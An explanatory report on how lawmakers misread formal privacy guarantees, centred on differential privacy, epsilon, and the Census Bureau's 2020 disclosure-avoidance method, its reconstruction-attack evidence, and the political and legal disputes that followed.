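# How lawmakers misread mathematical guarantees of privacy and safety, and what it does to regulation

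## What is a formal guarantee, and what does it leave out?

A formal guarantee is a proved statement that a procedure has a precise property whenever stated assumptions hold. Cryptographers use such proofs to show that breaking a cipher would require solving a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Statisticians use them to show that there is a limit to how much a published table can change an outsider's beliefs about any one respondent. These guarantees are narrow, but they hold without exception when their assumptions are met, which is true of few other claims about privacy or safety.

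In this report, "lawmakers" means legislators, ministers, agency heads, regulators and judges, whose reading of a technical claim can become a binding rule. They seldom read the theorem itself, and instead read a shorter sentence about it in a briefing, a sales brochure or a court filing. The fullest example is the dispute over how the Census Bureau protected answers to the 2020 US Census, and over the June 2026 order banning statistical noise. To see what the shorter sentence leaves out, one first needs to know what the full statement contains.

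### Proofs, tests, certificates and promises

*Differential Privacy*, a primer for readers without mathematical training (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2018), compares proving a privacy guarantee to proving that a number is even. To prove that a number is even, one shows that it is divisible by two, and to prove a privacy guarantee, one shows that a computation meets the constraints in a definition. The guarantee then holds for every database and every attack that the definition covers, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

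In a test, someone picks an attack, runs it against a system and reports what happened. A successful attack shows that the system is weak, but a failed one shows only that this attack, as this tester ran it, did not work. Older ways of anonymising data have often been defeated by attacks that people devised after the data had been released. Unlike a proof, which concerns a description of the system, a test can run against the real system, including its bugs. Tests and proofs can also lead to different conclusions. The Census Bureau's earlier method had no formal guarantee, and the bureau concluded from its own simulated attack that the method was vulnerable. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2025) recounts this history and proves a formal guarantee for a close relative of that method.

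A certificate is a third party's judgement that a system meets a standard. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, favour certification partly because it would let non-experts rely on a system without understanding the details of its guarantee. A certifier might check a proof, run tests or inspect the access controls, and the certificate's reliability depends on the standard and on how carefully the certifier applies it.

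Unlike a theorem, a promise commits a person or an institution to something, and others can hold them to it. Even experts can easily blur the difference. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, the field's standard textbook, introduce differential privacy as a promise from a data holder to a data subject: "You will not be affected, adversely or otherwise", by letting your data into a study. The next page qualifies this with the word "essentially" and a number that measures the size of the qualification. A reader who stopped at the promise would come away with a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

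### The five parts

A formal guarantee has five parts. A public statement that omits or changes any of them misdescribes the guarantee, even if its author meant well.

- The *property* is what the proof establishes. "Privacy" is too vague to prove. "One person's answer can make no published result more than three times as likely" is precise enough.
- The *unit* is whatever the property protects: a person, a household, or perhaps only a single purchase.
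- The *number* sets the strength of the protection.
- The *assumptions* are the conditions that the proof needs, such as a sound source of randomness.
- The *object* is the thing that has the property. Usually this is an algorithm, a procedure written out in mathematics. Listeners tend to take it for the deployed system, with its software, servers and staff.

*Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics* (2025), by Bailie and colleagues, divides the mathematical side of a privacy guarantee more finely, into five questions: who is eligible for protection, where the protection extends, what its granularity is, how to measure a change in the output, and how much change the guarantee permits. According to the paper, a different answer to any of these questions produces a different guarantee, even if the final number stays the same.

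### Differential privacy and epsilon

Differential privacy shows all five parts clearly, and it is the guarantee lawmakers have argued about most. Researchers first presented it in 2006. *Differential privacy from axioms* (2025) opens by saying that it "has won" and is now the default formal meaning of privacy in theory and practice. Dwork and Roth stress that it is a definition, not an algorithm, so many methods can satisfy it, some far more accurate than others.

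The definition compares two runs of the same analysis. One run uses a database *D* that includes a given person's data, and the other uses a database *D′* that is identical except that this person's data are missing. Write *M* for the method and *S* for any set of results it might publish. Then *M* is differentially private if, for every such pair of databases and every *S*,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta,$$

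and if the same holds with *D* and *D′* exchanged. In words, the probability of any output with a person's data is at most *e* to the power epsilon times its probability without them, plus a small allowance called delta. When epsilon is small, *e* to the epsilon is close to 1 + epsilon, so an epsilon of 0.01 permits a change of about 1%. At an epsilon of 1 the factor is 2.7.

The probabilities come from random choices that the method makes, not from uncertainty about the data. This randomness is unavoidable because, as Nissim and colleagues point out, a method whose output never changed when one person left would have to ignore that person and, by the same argument, everyone else. In their example, 5,603 students in a sample of 10,000 have a grade average of at least 3.0. A differentially private count might be 5,521 on one run and 5,586 on the next.

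When delta is zero, a result that is impossible without a person's data must also be impossible with it, so the method can never publish even one randomly chosen raw record. A positive delta relaxes this rule. A method that published the whole database with probability delta, and otherwise nothing, would satisfy the inequality, so practitioners keep delta extremely small. Near and Darais warn that two guarantees with the same epsilon and different deltas are not directly comparable.

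### A worked example: randomised response

Randomised response, the simplest differentially private method, is older than the definition of differential privacy. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. Suppose a survey asks whether respondents have ever evaded tax. Each respondent flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully, and if it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" or "no" according to the second flip.

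Someone whose true answer is "yes" then says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, while someone whose true answer is "no" says "yes" only as a result of the coin flips, with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and it is also 3 for the answer "no", with the two people's probabilities swapped. So *e* to the epsilon is 3, epsilon is ln 3, or about 1.1, and delta is zero.

By Bayes' rule, the same factor limits what an observer can infer. If an interviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a respondent has evaded tax, the odds are 1 to 9. Hearing "yes" multiplies the odds by 3, to 3 to 9, which raises the interviewer's estimate to 25%. Hearing "no" lowers it to about 3.6%. The respondent can still plausibly deny evading tax, even though the interviewer has learned something from the answer.

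The survey remains useful because the analyst knows how the noise was generated. If 100 people in a group of 1,000 are evaders, about 75 of them say "yes", along with about 225 of the other 900. From these 300 yeses, the analyst can subtract the 250 expected from coin flips alone and double the remainder to estimate that there are 100 evaders. The typical error is about 27 people. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) notes that Google has used a tool that builds on the method to detect security problems in its Chrome browser.

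Changing the odds of the coin flips changes epsilon. *Bayesian Adversarial Privacy* (2026) gives the general rule that if the method reports the false answer with probability *w*, epsilon is ln((1 − *w*)/*w*). The table applies this rule to the same group of 1,000.

| Chance that the reported answer is false | Epsilon | A "yes" raises a 10% suspicion to | Typical error in the count of 1,000 people |
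|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.2 | 12% | 157 people |
| 25% | 1.1 | 25% | 27 people |
| 10% | 2.2 | 50% | 12 people |
| 1% | 4.6 | 92% | 3 people |

Every row describes a differentially private survey. In the top row, the interviewer learns almost nothing about the respondent, and the analyst learns little about the group. In the bottom row, a "yes" comes close to revealing the respondent's true answer.

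This example has all five parts. The property is the limit on the ratio, the unit is one person's single answer, and the number is epsilon. The assumptions are that the coins are fair, that respondents follow them, and that nobody else sees how they land. The object is the procedure. If an interviewer peeks at the coin, the survey loses its guarantee, though the theorem is still true.

### What the inequality does not promise

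Differential privacy does not keep facts about groups secret. Dwork and Roth use the example of a medical study that shows smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a customer smokes may then raise the customer's premium. The study would have affected the smoker in this way whether or not the smoker took part, so the definition does not count it as a breach.

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that one could not learn without it. *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* explains why no useful database can meet that goal. Suppose Alan Turing's height is a secret, and an attacker knows only that he is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. A database of average heights would reveal his height to the attacker, even if his own data was never in it. Differential privacy therefore offers a weaker guarantee,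 which compares the risk of joining a database with the risk of staying out.

For the same reason, the guarantee does not set an absolute level of risk. Nissim and colleagues imagine Gertrude, who pays $1,000 a year for $100,000 of life insurance because her insurer puts her chance of dying within the year at 1%. A medical study finds that coffee drinkers have more strokes. Gertrude drinks coffee, so the insurer raises its estimate to 2% and her premium doubles to $2,000, although she took no part in the study. If she had taken part and the researchers had used an epsilon of 0.01, the estimate could have risen to at most 2.02% and the premium to $2,020. The guarantee limits only the extra $20 that could result from her taking part, not the $1,000 increase that results from the study's finding.

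Epsilons also add up across analyses of the same data, so ten releases at 0.1 each give a total of 1. A tax survey that asked the same people its question twice, with fresh coin flips, would have an epsilon of 2.2, and two yeses would raise the interviewer's suspicion of a respondent from 10% to 50%. The guarantee is similarly much weaker for groups, such as families, than for individuals. If the four members of a household are bound to share a trait, four yeses multiply the odds by 81 and raise a 10% suspicion to 90%.

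The mathematics also does not protect the raw data. Randomised response has no raw data to protect, since the true answers never leave the respondents. Most statistical agencies, however, collect exact answers and add noise only on publication. Near and Darais state that a breach of the raw data would "completely nullify" the guarantee for that dataset. The proof would still be correct, but it does not cover such a leak.

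### How a true guarantee misleads

Much of the trouble comes from epsilon, because "differentially private" is a true description at any finite value. Nissim and colleagues suggest values between about 1/1000 and 1. Near and Darais also treat 1 or less as conservative, but they report that many real deployments have used values between 1 and 20. At 20, the definition allows a result to be up to 485 million times as likely with a person's data as without it. That is the worst case, and Near and Darais acknowledge that large values may still give meaningful protection in some settings. *Connecting Randomized Response, Post-Randomization, Differential Privacy and t-Closeness via Deniability and Permutation* (2018) judges even an epsilon of 2 too weak, since it can leave a respondent little room for denial.

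A small epsilon can also mislead. Bailie and colleagues show this with invariants, figures an agency publishes exactly as counted. An agency can build invariants into the definition by comparing only databases that agree on them. The more figures it exempts, the fewer comparisons remain and the lower epsilon can be. At the extreme, the exempt figures determine every record, so the agency publishes the entire database with an epsilon of zero. Bailie and colleagues write that comparing epsilons without the other terms is like comparing the face values of different currencies without the exchange rates.

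Misunderstandings about what a guarantee covers and what it assumes are harder to notice. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), on commitments that AI agents cannot break, describes a payment that a system records as within budget. The proof that the record respects the budget can be perfect even if the payment service charges extra fees. The paper draws on the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's older observation that a proof connects a system to a model of it but cannot connect the model to the world. *ShannonProver* (2026), which automates proofs in cryptography, includes a similar warning that users may mistake a machine-checked proof for an unconditional guarantee about a working product.

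Both sellers and supporters produce such readings. In the final version of its guidelines, published in March 2025, NIST's example of a claim that needs care is a software vendor's assurance that re-identifying anyone in a database will be "impossible". The Leadership Conference Education Fund (2025), a civil rights group that defends the census method, tells policymakers in *"Differential Privacy" in the U.S. Census* that the noise is there "so that no one's information can be identified". The two-page explainer openly acknowledges the trade-off with accuracy, but that sentence doesn't mention epsilon or compare joining with staying out. Taken literally, it implies that any correct guess about a respondent breaks the guarantee. The theorem allows such guesses and limits only how much the respondent's own answer adds to them.

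## What did the Census Bureau guarantee in 2020, and why did it change its method?

Title 13 of the US Code, which governs the census, forbids the Census Bureau to publish data that could identify an individual. Employees who disclose someone's answers face heavy penalties. The census has had a confidentiality rule of this kind since 1929.

The law does not define "identify". According to *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), a National Academies review by outside experts, the word might cover only names and addresses. It might also cover characteristics such as age and race, or even facts about a group, such as the race of everyone on a block. The bureau has come to read it broadly. No method can meet the broadest reading, because any useful table helps someone make a better guess about some person. The bureau has therefore had to decide how much its tables may reveal, and it has changed that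 decision several times.

### Suppression and swapping

In 1980 the bureau withheld figures that described very few people. But if a table gives a total of ten residents and shows nine of them, a reader can find the tenth by subtraction, so the bureau has to hide other figures as well. Withholding figures also conflicts with redistricting, because states need the population of every census block, the smallest area the bureau maps, to draw voting districts of equal size. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) applied the 1980 rules to the 2010 data and found that they would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level tables that states use for redistricting.

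From 1990 the bureau relied on swapping. It exchanged the records of some households, especially ones that stood out in their neighbourhood, with those of similar households elsewhere. Swapping did not change the number of people or households in each area. According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), the bureau decided in 1999 to extend swapping to the redistricting data, and in 2008 to strengthen it for the next census. On its web page *Understanding Differential Privacy*, the bureau counts swapping as "noise" too.

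Swapping protects people by creating doubt about which records have moved. Anyone who knew the swapping rate and the rule for choosing households could work out how likely a given record was to have stayed in place, so the bureau kept both secret. As a result, researchers could not correct for the errors that swapping caused, and nobody outside the bureau could check how much protection it gave.

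### The reconstruction experiment

For 2010 the bureau published more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for single blocks, some of which had one resident. It was far more careful with individual records, releasing only a 10% sample and locating each person only within an area of at least 100,000 people. This difference made sense if nobody could reconstruct individual records from the tables, and between 2016 and 2018 the bureau tested whether that was possible.

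In the simplest cases, the test can be done without a computer. One 2010 table shows that a block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident, who was White. A second table shows that the block's White resident was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he was not Hispanic. Combining the tables gives a record that appears in none of them. In larger blocks, each published count is a sum over unknown records, so the tables form a system of equations that software can solve. For one block in Jefferson County, Alabama, exactly one set of 16 people fits all the tables.

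Abowd and colleagues used 34 sets of tables to reconstruct the block, sex, age, race and Hispanic origin of all 308,745,538 people in the 2010 census. They then compared the results with the confidential records.

- 46.6% of the reconstructed records matched a real one exactly. The bureau's first estimate was 46.48%.
- About 71% matched in the first estimate if the age could be wrong by a year.
- 91.9% matched if the age only had to fall in the right band, such as 30 to 34.

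A reconstructed record has no name attached. To re-identify people, an attacker has to match the records by block, sex and age to an outside list of names, and so learn the race and Hispanic origin of the people on it. The 46.48% doesn't include this step, though *Equitable differential privacy*, an article on how the bureau consulted its users, describes it as the share of the population that the bureau could "re-identify". Using commercial lists from around 2010, the bureau first estimated that an attacker could correctly re-identify 17% of the population. When it replaced the lists with the names, addresses and ages in its own files, as a worst case, the share rose to 58%.

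The bureau used these results to justify its new method, but for years it published only summaries and court declarations. The National Academies panel asked for the full description and did not get it. The paper by Abowd and colleagues, published since, gives larger totals, with 68 million people correctly matched using the commercial lists and 209 million using the bureau's own data.

### How much of the matching was chance?

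Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, of the University of Minnesota, objected that the bureau's experiment was like a clinical trial without a control group. Many blocks are racially uniform, and people of every common age live almost everywhere, so even invented records will often match real ones. They simulated random records and concluded that chance would produce most of the bureau's matches. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* adds that guessing the majority race of each block works about as well as the reconstruction. The note calls this guess a "non-attack" because the bureau intends its data to reveal a block's majority race.

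Abowd and colleagues reply that Ruggles and Van Riper let one real record count as a match for many invented ones, which overstated how well chance performs. They also ran the missing control. The table gives the percentage of guesses about race and Hispanic origin that were right. The last two columns are limited to people who were the only one of their sex and age band on their block, were not of the block's most common race and ethnicity, and lived where the census tables allow a single reconstruction.

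| Method of guessing | Everyone, commercial lists | Everyone, bureau's own data | People who stand out, commercial lists | People who stand out, bureau's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 41.2 | 77.9 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| The block's most common race and ethnicity | 45.9 | 76.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| At random, in the block's proportions | 39.9 | 66.3 | 20.9 | 20.2 |

The critics were right about the headline figures, since across the whole population the reconstruction did no better than a simple guess. Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2026) still write in *Denoising the US Census* that the flaws in swapping exposed the data of 50 to 180 million people. That range matches the early estimates of 17% and 58% of the population, which include everyone whose race a stranger could have guessed from the neighbourhood.

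The bureau was right about the people who stand out. A guess based on the rest of the block nearly always fails for them, so an attacker can be right 95% of the time only because their own answers went into the tables. Differential privacy makes the same comparison, between results with and without one person's data. But the group is small. The paper's abstract mentions 3.4 million such people, and even with the bureau's own data as the outside list, the attack made a guess for only 2.4 million of them and got 2.3 million right. With the commercial lists it got about 560,000 right, or 0.2% of the population.

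Abowd and colleagues regard these figures as a minimum. They left out most of the tables, including those on households, which could reveal a same-sex marriage or an adopted child. They also used a strict definition of the group. If it included everyone whose race and ethnicity differ from the most common on a block of fewer than 100 people, the group would grow to about 24 million, and more than half of the guesses about them were right.

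Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables, so no single one proves anything. Abowd and colleagues responded by calculating how much two valid reconstructions can differ. When ages are grouped into bands, 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, have only one possible reconstruction, and an attacker can verify this from the published tables alone. But the attacker can only be certain that the reconstruction matches the file the bureau used to make the tables, in which it had already swapped some households. In blocks of fewer than ten people, only 74% of the records in that file agree with what residents reported.

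An outsider would also struggle to confirm a match, since the records needed to check it are in the bureau's files. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, finds no documented case of anyone outside the bureau using decennial data to reveal an identified person's answers. So the experiment showed a weakness, but not that anyone had exploited it.

Whether this justified a new method depends partly on the alternatives. Abowd and colleagues ran the same attack against stronger swapping. When they swapped 5% of homes, the attacker was still correct for 97% or 98% of the people who stand out. When they swapped half of all homes, the attacker was correct for three-quarters of them, but most statistics were far less accurate than with the bureau's chosen method. With that method, the attacker was correct about 22% of the time, close to the roughly 20% expected from random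 guessing. The bureau ran this comparison itself, some years after choosing the method.

### How the 2020 system worked

In December 2018 the bureau announced in its plan for the census that it would use differential privacy. The plan described the method as adding noise "in a way that protects each respondent's identity". Differential privacy limits how much taking part in the census can add to a person's privacy risk. The description omitted the size of that limit and presented it as unqualified protection.

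The system's core is a program called the TopDown algorithm. For the redistricting data, which states received in August 2021, it worked as follows.

1. It counted the people in every geographic unit at six levels: nation, state, county, tract, block group and block. Each person fell into one of 2,016 categories, defined by type of housing, Hispanic origin, adult or child, and 63 combinations of races. The program took 2,603 counts for each unit, from the total population to the number of people in each category.
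2. It added a random whole number, positive or negative, to each count. The numbers followed a bell-shaped distribution, whose width depended on how much of an overall privacy budget officials had assigned to that kind of count at that level. This produced more than 10 billion noisy counts.
3. It kept a few figures exact, the invariants. They were the population of each state, and the number of homes and the number and type of "group quarters", such as prisons and dormitories, in each block.
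4. Starting with the nation and working down to the blocks, it looked for the figures closest to the noisy counts that were whole numbers, were never negative, and added up from one level to the next.
5. It turned the result into a file of artificial records, one for each person, and the bureau tabulated these.

The mathematical guarantee comes from the second step. The later steps use the noisy counts and the invariants, not the confidential records, so they add no privacy loss beyond what the invariants reveal. In 2017 the bureau planned to keep many more figures exact, including the population of every block. By late 2018 it had proposed dropping most of them because they weakened the protection and made noise harder to add, but it did not settle the list of invariants until November 2020.

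The fourth step introduces bias. Suppose that ten blocks have no residents of a certain race, and that the noise adds 2 to five of the counts and subtracts 2 from the other five. The noisy counts still sum to zero, the correct total. If the program changes the negative counts to zero, the total becomes 10. Since the state's population is fixed, the program then has to subtract 10 people elsewhere. TopDown's optimisation is subtler, but Ghazi and colleagues point out that no method can rule out negative counts and stay unbiased. They find that TopDown tends to overstate the population of small places and understate that of large ones. British statisticians who tried a similar top-down method on mortality data also reported significant bias.

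The program also processed people and homes separately, which led to impossible results. Some blocks in the published data have residents but only vacant homes, and others have occupied homes but no residents.

### What an epsilon of 17.14 means

The bureau announced an epsilon of 17.14 for the tables of people and 2.47 for the tables of housing units. In the first test release, in October 2019, the values had been 4 and 2. The bureau raised them as users complained about errors, and later tables brought the combined figure to 53. It never set a limit for all its 2020 products together.

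The number *e* to the power 17.14 is about 28 million, so the guarantee allows a published result to be up to 28 million times as likely with one version of a person's record as with another. An attacker who thought a claim about someone had a one in a million chance of being true could become 97% sure of it. This bound rules out very little, but it is a limit on the worst case, and an attacker would get near it only if several unlikely things happened together.

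- The attacker would have to know essentially everything about everyone else in the country.
- The attacker would have to combine all the noisy counts that the person's record could affect, at every level from nation to block.
- The record would have to differ from the alternative in every respect that the tables measure. Someone who already knows a person's address and age, and wants only to learn their race, gains less.
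- The random noise would have to fall in an extraordinarily revealing way.

The bureau's accounting shows how unlikely the last condition is. It measured the privacy loss with a quantity called rho. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, give the definition. A method *M* has a privacy loss of rho if, for any two databases *x* and *x′* that differ in one person's record,

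$$D_\alpha\big(M(x)\,\|\,M(x')\big) \le \rho\,\alpha \quad \text{for every } \alpha > 1,$$

where *D* is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how easily one can tell two probability distributions apart. The databases differ by a replaced record, not a missing one, because the total population is an invariant.

Rho was 2.63 for the redistricting data. One value of rho corresponds to a whole curve of epsilons, each with its own delta, the small allowance in the definition of differential privacy. A standard conversion is

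$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Delta here is an upper limit on the chance that the privacy loss exceeds epsilon. With rho at 2.63, the loss exceeds 9.6 at most one time in 100, and 14.7 at most one time in a million. The bureau's epsilons look so large because it quoted them at a delta of one in ten billion. The definition implies that the average loss is at most rho, which corresponds to multiplying the attacker's odds by about 14. Even an all-knowing attacker's 10% suspicion would typically rise to about 61%, not to near certainty.

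Abowd and colleagues warn in the TopDown paper that no single point on the curve summarises the protection, so the 28 million is not an estimate of anyone's risk. Neither is the factor of 14, because real attackers know much less than the definition assumes. The best evidence about actual attackers is the bureau's simulated attack, in which the new method cut the success rate to about that of random guessing. This is a test result rather than a guarantee, and it covers only one kind of attack.

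Su, Su and Wang (2026) found in *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting* that the bureau's accounting overstated the privacy loss from the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File, the larger set of tables that followed the redistricting data. The file's rho of 4.9622 is an upper limit on that loss. The researchers computed the exact loss for all 946 pairs of budget allocations that the file uses, which earlier methods were too slow to do. The bureau could have given the same protection with 15% to 25% less noise variance, which would have made the typical random error 8% to 13% smaller.

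### The guarantee in five parts

| Part | What the bureau guaranteed | What it did not guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Changing one record can shift the probability of any set of noisy counts only by a limited amount | That nobody can guess a person's race or age, or learn facts about a community |
| Unit | One person in the tables of people, one home in the tables of housing | The same strength of protection for a whole family |
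| Number | A rho of 2.63 for the redistricting data, or epsilons of 17.14 and 2.47 | A small worst-case risk, or a limit on all 2020 products together |
| Assumptions | The noise is random and secret, and the attacker may know anything else | Protection for whatever the invariants reveal |
| Object | The algorithm that turns confidential records into published tables | The safety of the stored answers, or software without errors |

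Two of these limits, the invariants and the software, have caused particular difficulty. The National Academies panel found it unclear how far the invariants weaken the guarantee. *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of how the algorithm affects redistricting in Texas, calls the algorithm's overall privacy guarantees "poorly understood". The bureau acknowledged in its plan that the code was highly complex and would need rigorous engineering and outside audits to remove major bugs.

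The guarantee does not cover accuracy. The Bureau adds noise of the same scale to large and small counts at a given geographic level, which distorts small counts proportionally more, as *Impacts of census differential privacy for small-area disease mapping* points out. An error of five people is 0.1% of a town of 5,000 but 10% of a village of 50.

### What the method did to the data

In 2021 Christopher Kenny and colleagues examined test versions of the data. They found that the method tended to undercount racially mixed voting precincts and still allowed an outsider to predict a person's race accurately. Abowd and colleagues replied that the second finding is not a failure of privacy. They gave the example of Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of residents identified as White alone. Anyone can usually guess a resident's race correctly there, whether or not that resident answered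 the census.

The bureau also made changes to address accuracy. For the final redistricting data, it aimed to keep the largest demographic group's share of the population within five percentage points of the collected figure 95% of the time in any area of more than 500 people. In 2023 Kenny and colleagues studied the noisy counts that the bureau had since released for its 2010 test data. They found that these counts were too noisy to use alone, but that the data were about as accurate as swapped data after TopDown's final steps. In most places the errors were no larger than those the census makes in counting people, though they could be substantial where few people lived.

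Many American governments are that small, and at first the algorithm worked especially badly for some of them. Towns, villages and American Indian reservations often cross the boundaries of the counties and tracts that TopDown worked through. The bureau seems to have fully recognised the problem only in December 2019, when users compared test data with the published 2010 figures. It then adjusted the geography, but users kept reporting anomalies in small places.

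Some of the remaining error was avoidable. Ghazi and colleagues, who work at Google, wrote a different program for the final steps, which combines the noisy counts more efficiently. It cut the error in county-level counts by race by 21% to 36%, and it used the same noise, so it did not weaken the privacy guarantee. Because the true records are confidential, the team tested the program by treating the published 2020 data as the truth and adding fresh noise to it, as the bureau also does.

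The National Academies panel supported the aim of stronger protection and declined to judge differential privacy in general, but criticized the decision to use it in 2020. The bureau adopted the method very late, had not tested it in a census and had no fallback. The Demographic and Housing Characteristics File did not appear until May 2023, with 36 tables at block level, compared with 73 in its 2010 counterpart. The panel also doubted that privacy budgets this large "provide much actual protection", though it reached this view without the full account of the bureau's simulated attack, which suggests more protection than the epsilon does.

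The panel recommended that for the 2030 census the bureau publish the exact population of every state, county, town and tribal area, however small. These counts would be invariants, so the guarantee would not cover them.

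## What did politicians, litigants and judges say the census method did?

On October 6, 2025, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs the Census Bureau, to investigate the 2020 census. In his letter, published in *Senator Banks Calls for Investigation into 2020 Census Miscounts and Data Integrity* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025), he makes claims about which figures differential privacy altered, which administration was responsible and which party gained. Most opponents of the method have made at least one of these claims, and the public record contains evidence on all of them.

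### Which figures did the noise change?

Banks writes that differential privacy "by design, scrambles the populations of states and voting districts". This is false for states, because each state's population was an invariant, which the bureau published exactly as counted. In their reply, *Census 2020*, the census data specialists Jarosz, Dick and Caal point out that the bureau's one-page explainer has this in bold type. A 2019 bureau memorandum that Banks cites in his letter also makes it clear.

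He is right about smaller areas. The noise changed the published population of blocks, and therefore of the districts that states build from them. Swapping, the earlier method, did not change those populations.

The size of the change depends on the area. When Alabama sued over the method in March 2021, it compared the 2010 census figures for its congressional districts with a test version to which the bureau had added noise.

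| District | 2010 census | Test version, November 2020 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 682,820 | 682,747 | −73 |
| 2 | 682,820 | 682,791 | −29 |
| 3 | 682,819 | 682,844 | +25 |
| 4 | 682,819 | 682,820 | +1 |
| 5 | 682,819 | 682,820 | +1 |
| 6 | 682,819 | 682,688 | −131 |
| 7 | 682,820 | 683,026 | +206 |

The largest difference is 0.03% of a district's population. The differences add up to zero because the program could move people around within Alabama's data but could not change the state's total. Errors were larger in small places. The count for Haleyville, a small town, rose by 1%. An analysis by Mike Mohrman, which Alabama cited, found that a test version displaced nearly 18% of Washington State's population at block level. The bureau deliberately made these test versions noisier than the final data, so they overstate the errors in the figures states later used.

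Even a difference of 206 people can matter in court, because states must draw congressional districts of nearly equal population. Alabama's 2010 districts differed by at most one person. Noise makes such precision impossible, but the precision was already partly illusory, because a census misses some people and counts others twice. The bureau estimates that it undercounted Florida by 3.48% in 2020, more than 100 times the largest error in Alabama's table.

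Banks also writes that voting districts are "called blocks for census purposes". A congressional district contains thousands of blocks, and anyone who confuses the two will expect the same percentage error in both. Alabama made a related mistake when it argued that errors "can compound" as blocks combine into larger areas. Suppose each of 10,000 blocks has a random error of about five people. Random errors mostly cancel, so the typical error in the total is 5 × √10,000, or 500, rather than the 50,000 it would be if every error went the same way. The bureau's separate noisy counts of tracts and counties reduced the error further, and Alabama's own table shows the result.

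### Which administration chose it?

Banks attributes the flawed figures to the Biden administration. Donald Trump was president when the bureau announced in September 2017 that it would use differential privacy, when it formally adopted the method in December 2018, and when it announced the final list of invariants on November 24, 2020. These dates come from *Alabama v. United States Department of Commerce* (2021), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama.

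The Biden administration published the results and was in office when the bureau fixed the final epsilon in June 2021. The main decision about the method under President Biden was to set epsilon much higher than in the test versions, which made the data more accurate than in those versions.

### Noise and counting error

Banks writes in the letter that differential privacy is "liable to mistaken count totals". His evidence is that the census counted too many people in eight states and too few in six. He concludes that Democrats gained at least six seats in Congress and the same number of votes in the Electoral College, which elects the president.

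The figures for the 14 states are real, but they come from the post-enumeration survey, in which the bureau interviews a sample of households independently of the census and compares the results. The survey measures counting errors, such as missing a household or counting a student both at college and at home. The estimates range from an undercount of 5.04% in Arkansas to an overcount of 6.79% in Hawaii. These errors were in the totals before the bureau added any noise, and it added none to state totals, so the noise cannot have caused them.

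Senator Jim Banks's own website reproduces a news item in which the writer Ken Klukowski attributes the Democratic gains to overcounts in Democratic states and undercounts in Republican ones, without mentioning noise (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025). The errors did not always follow that pattern. Jarosz and colleagues note that the counts were too high in Utah as well as Massachusetts, and too low in Illinois as well as Arkansas.

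Counting errors may still have cost some states seats. Florida missed an additional seat by 171,561 people, and the bureau estimates that it undercounted the state by about 760,000. Jarosz and colleagues reply to Banks that the national undercount was only 0.24%, which is not statistically significant. But overcounts in some states cancel undercounts in others, so a small national figure does not show that each state received the right number of seats. After the 2010 census, the same kind of survey found no significant error in any state.

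Banks asks the bureau to republish the 2020 results from the raw data. That would change the published populations of towns and districts, but it could not move a seat from one state to another, because the published state totals contain no noise. To move seats, the government would have to adjust the count using the survey's estimates, and federal law forbids using statistical sampling to divide seats among the states.

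### Alabama's lawsuit

Alabama, Representative Robert Aderholt and two voters sued in March 2021, with support from 16 other states. Alabama's lawyers understood the method better than Banks did four years later. They correctly listed the invariants and the dates of the bureau's decision, and explained that an epsilon of zero would make the data useless while an infinite epsilon would offer no protection. They also complained that the bureau had not shown that differential privacy protected people better than swapping, although a bureau presentation in January 2020 had compared the two.

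Their strongest evidence was the absurd results in the test data. In Alabama, more than 13,000 blocks had children but no adults, compared with five in the 2010 figures. In one test version, the block containing Washington State's prison for women was 25% female. These results did appear in the test data, but they came from the bureau's processing of early, noisier versions.

The lawyers also mistakenly call epsilon "the intended error rate" at one point, though a larger epsilon brings smaller errors. The mistake made little difference to their case, because they argued that the epsilon was "immaterial". In their view, federal law entitled states to the actual counts, so any deliberate change was unlawful, however small. This is a legal argument about what "tabulations of population" means, and it doesn't depend on misunderstanding differential privacy.

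### An objection that states the guarantee correctly

The most probing criticism in the case came from Jane Bambauer, then a law professor at the University of Arizona. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Jane Bambauer* (Bambauer, 2021), filed in support of Alabama, begins by accurately stating what differential privacy guarantees.

She objects that this is the wrong thing to guarantee. The definition covers an attacker who knows everything about everyone except one detail about one person. To protect a resident's Hispanic status, for example, the bureau must defeat an attacker who knows the Hispanic status of every other resident. She contrasts this with a rule American courts use for negligence, which multiplies the probability of a harm by its size and weighs the result against the burden of preventing it. Differential privacy ignores how likely an attack is, and so, in her view, needlessly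 sacrifices accuracy to prevent attacks that nobody will carry out.

To show the loss of accuracy, she applied the method to Alabama's weekly COVID-19 figures. With an epsilon of 1, the 420 cases in Jefferson County became 237 and the 196 in Madison County became 626. With an epsilon of 16, they became 417 and 200.

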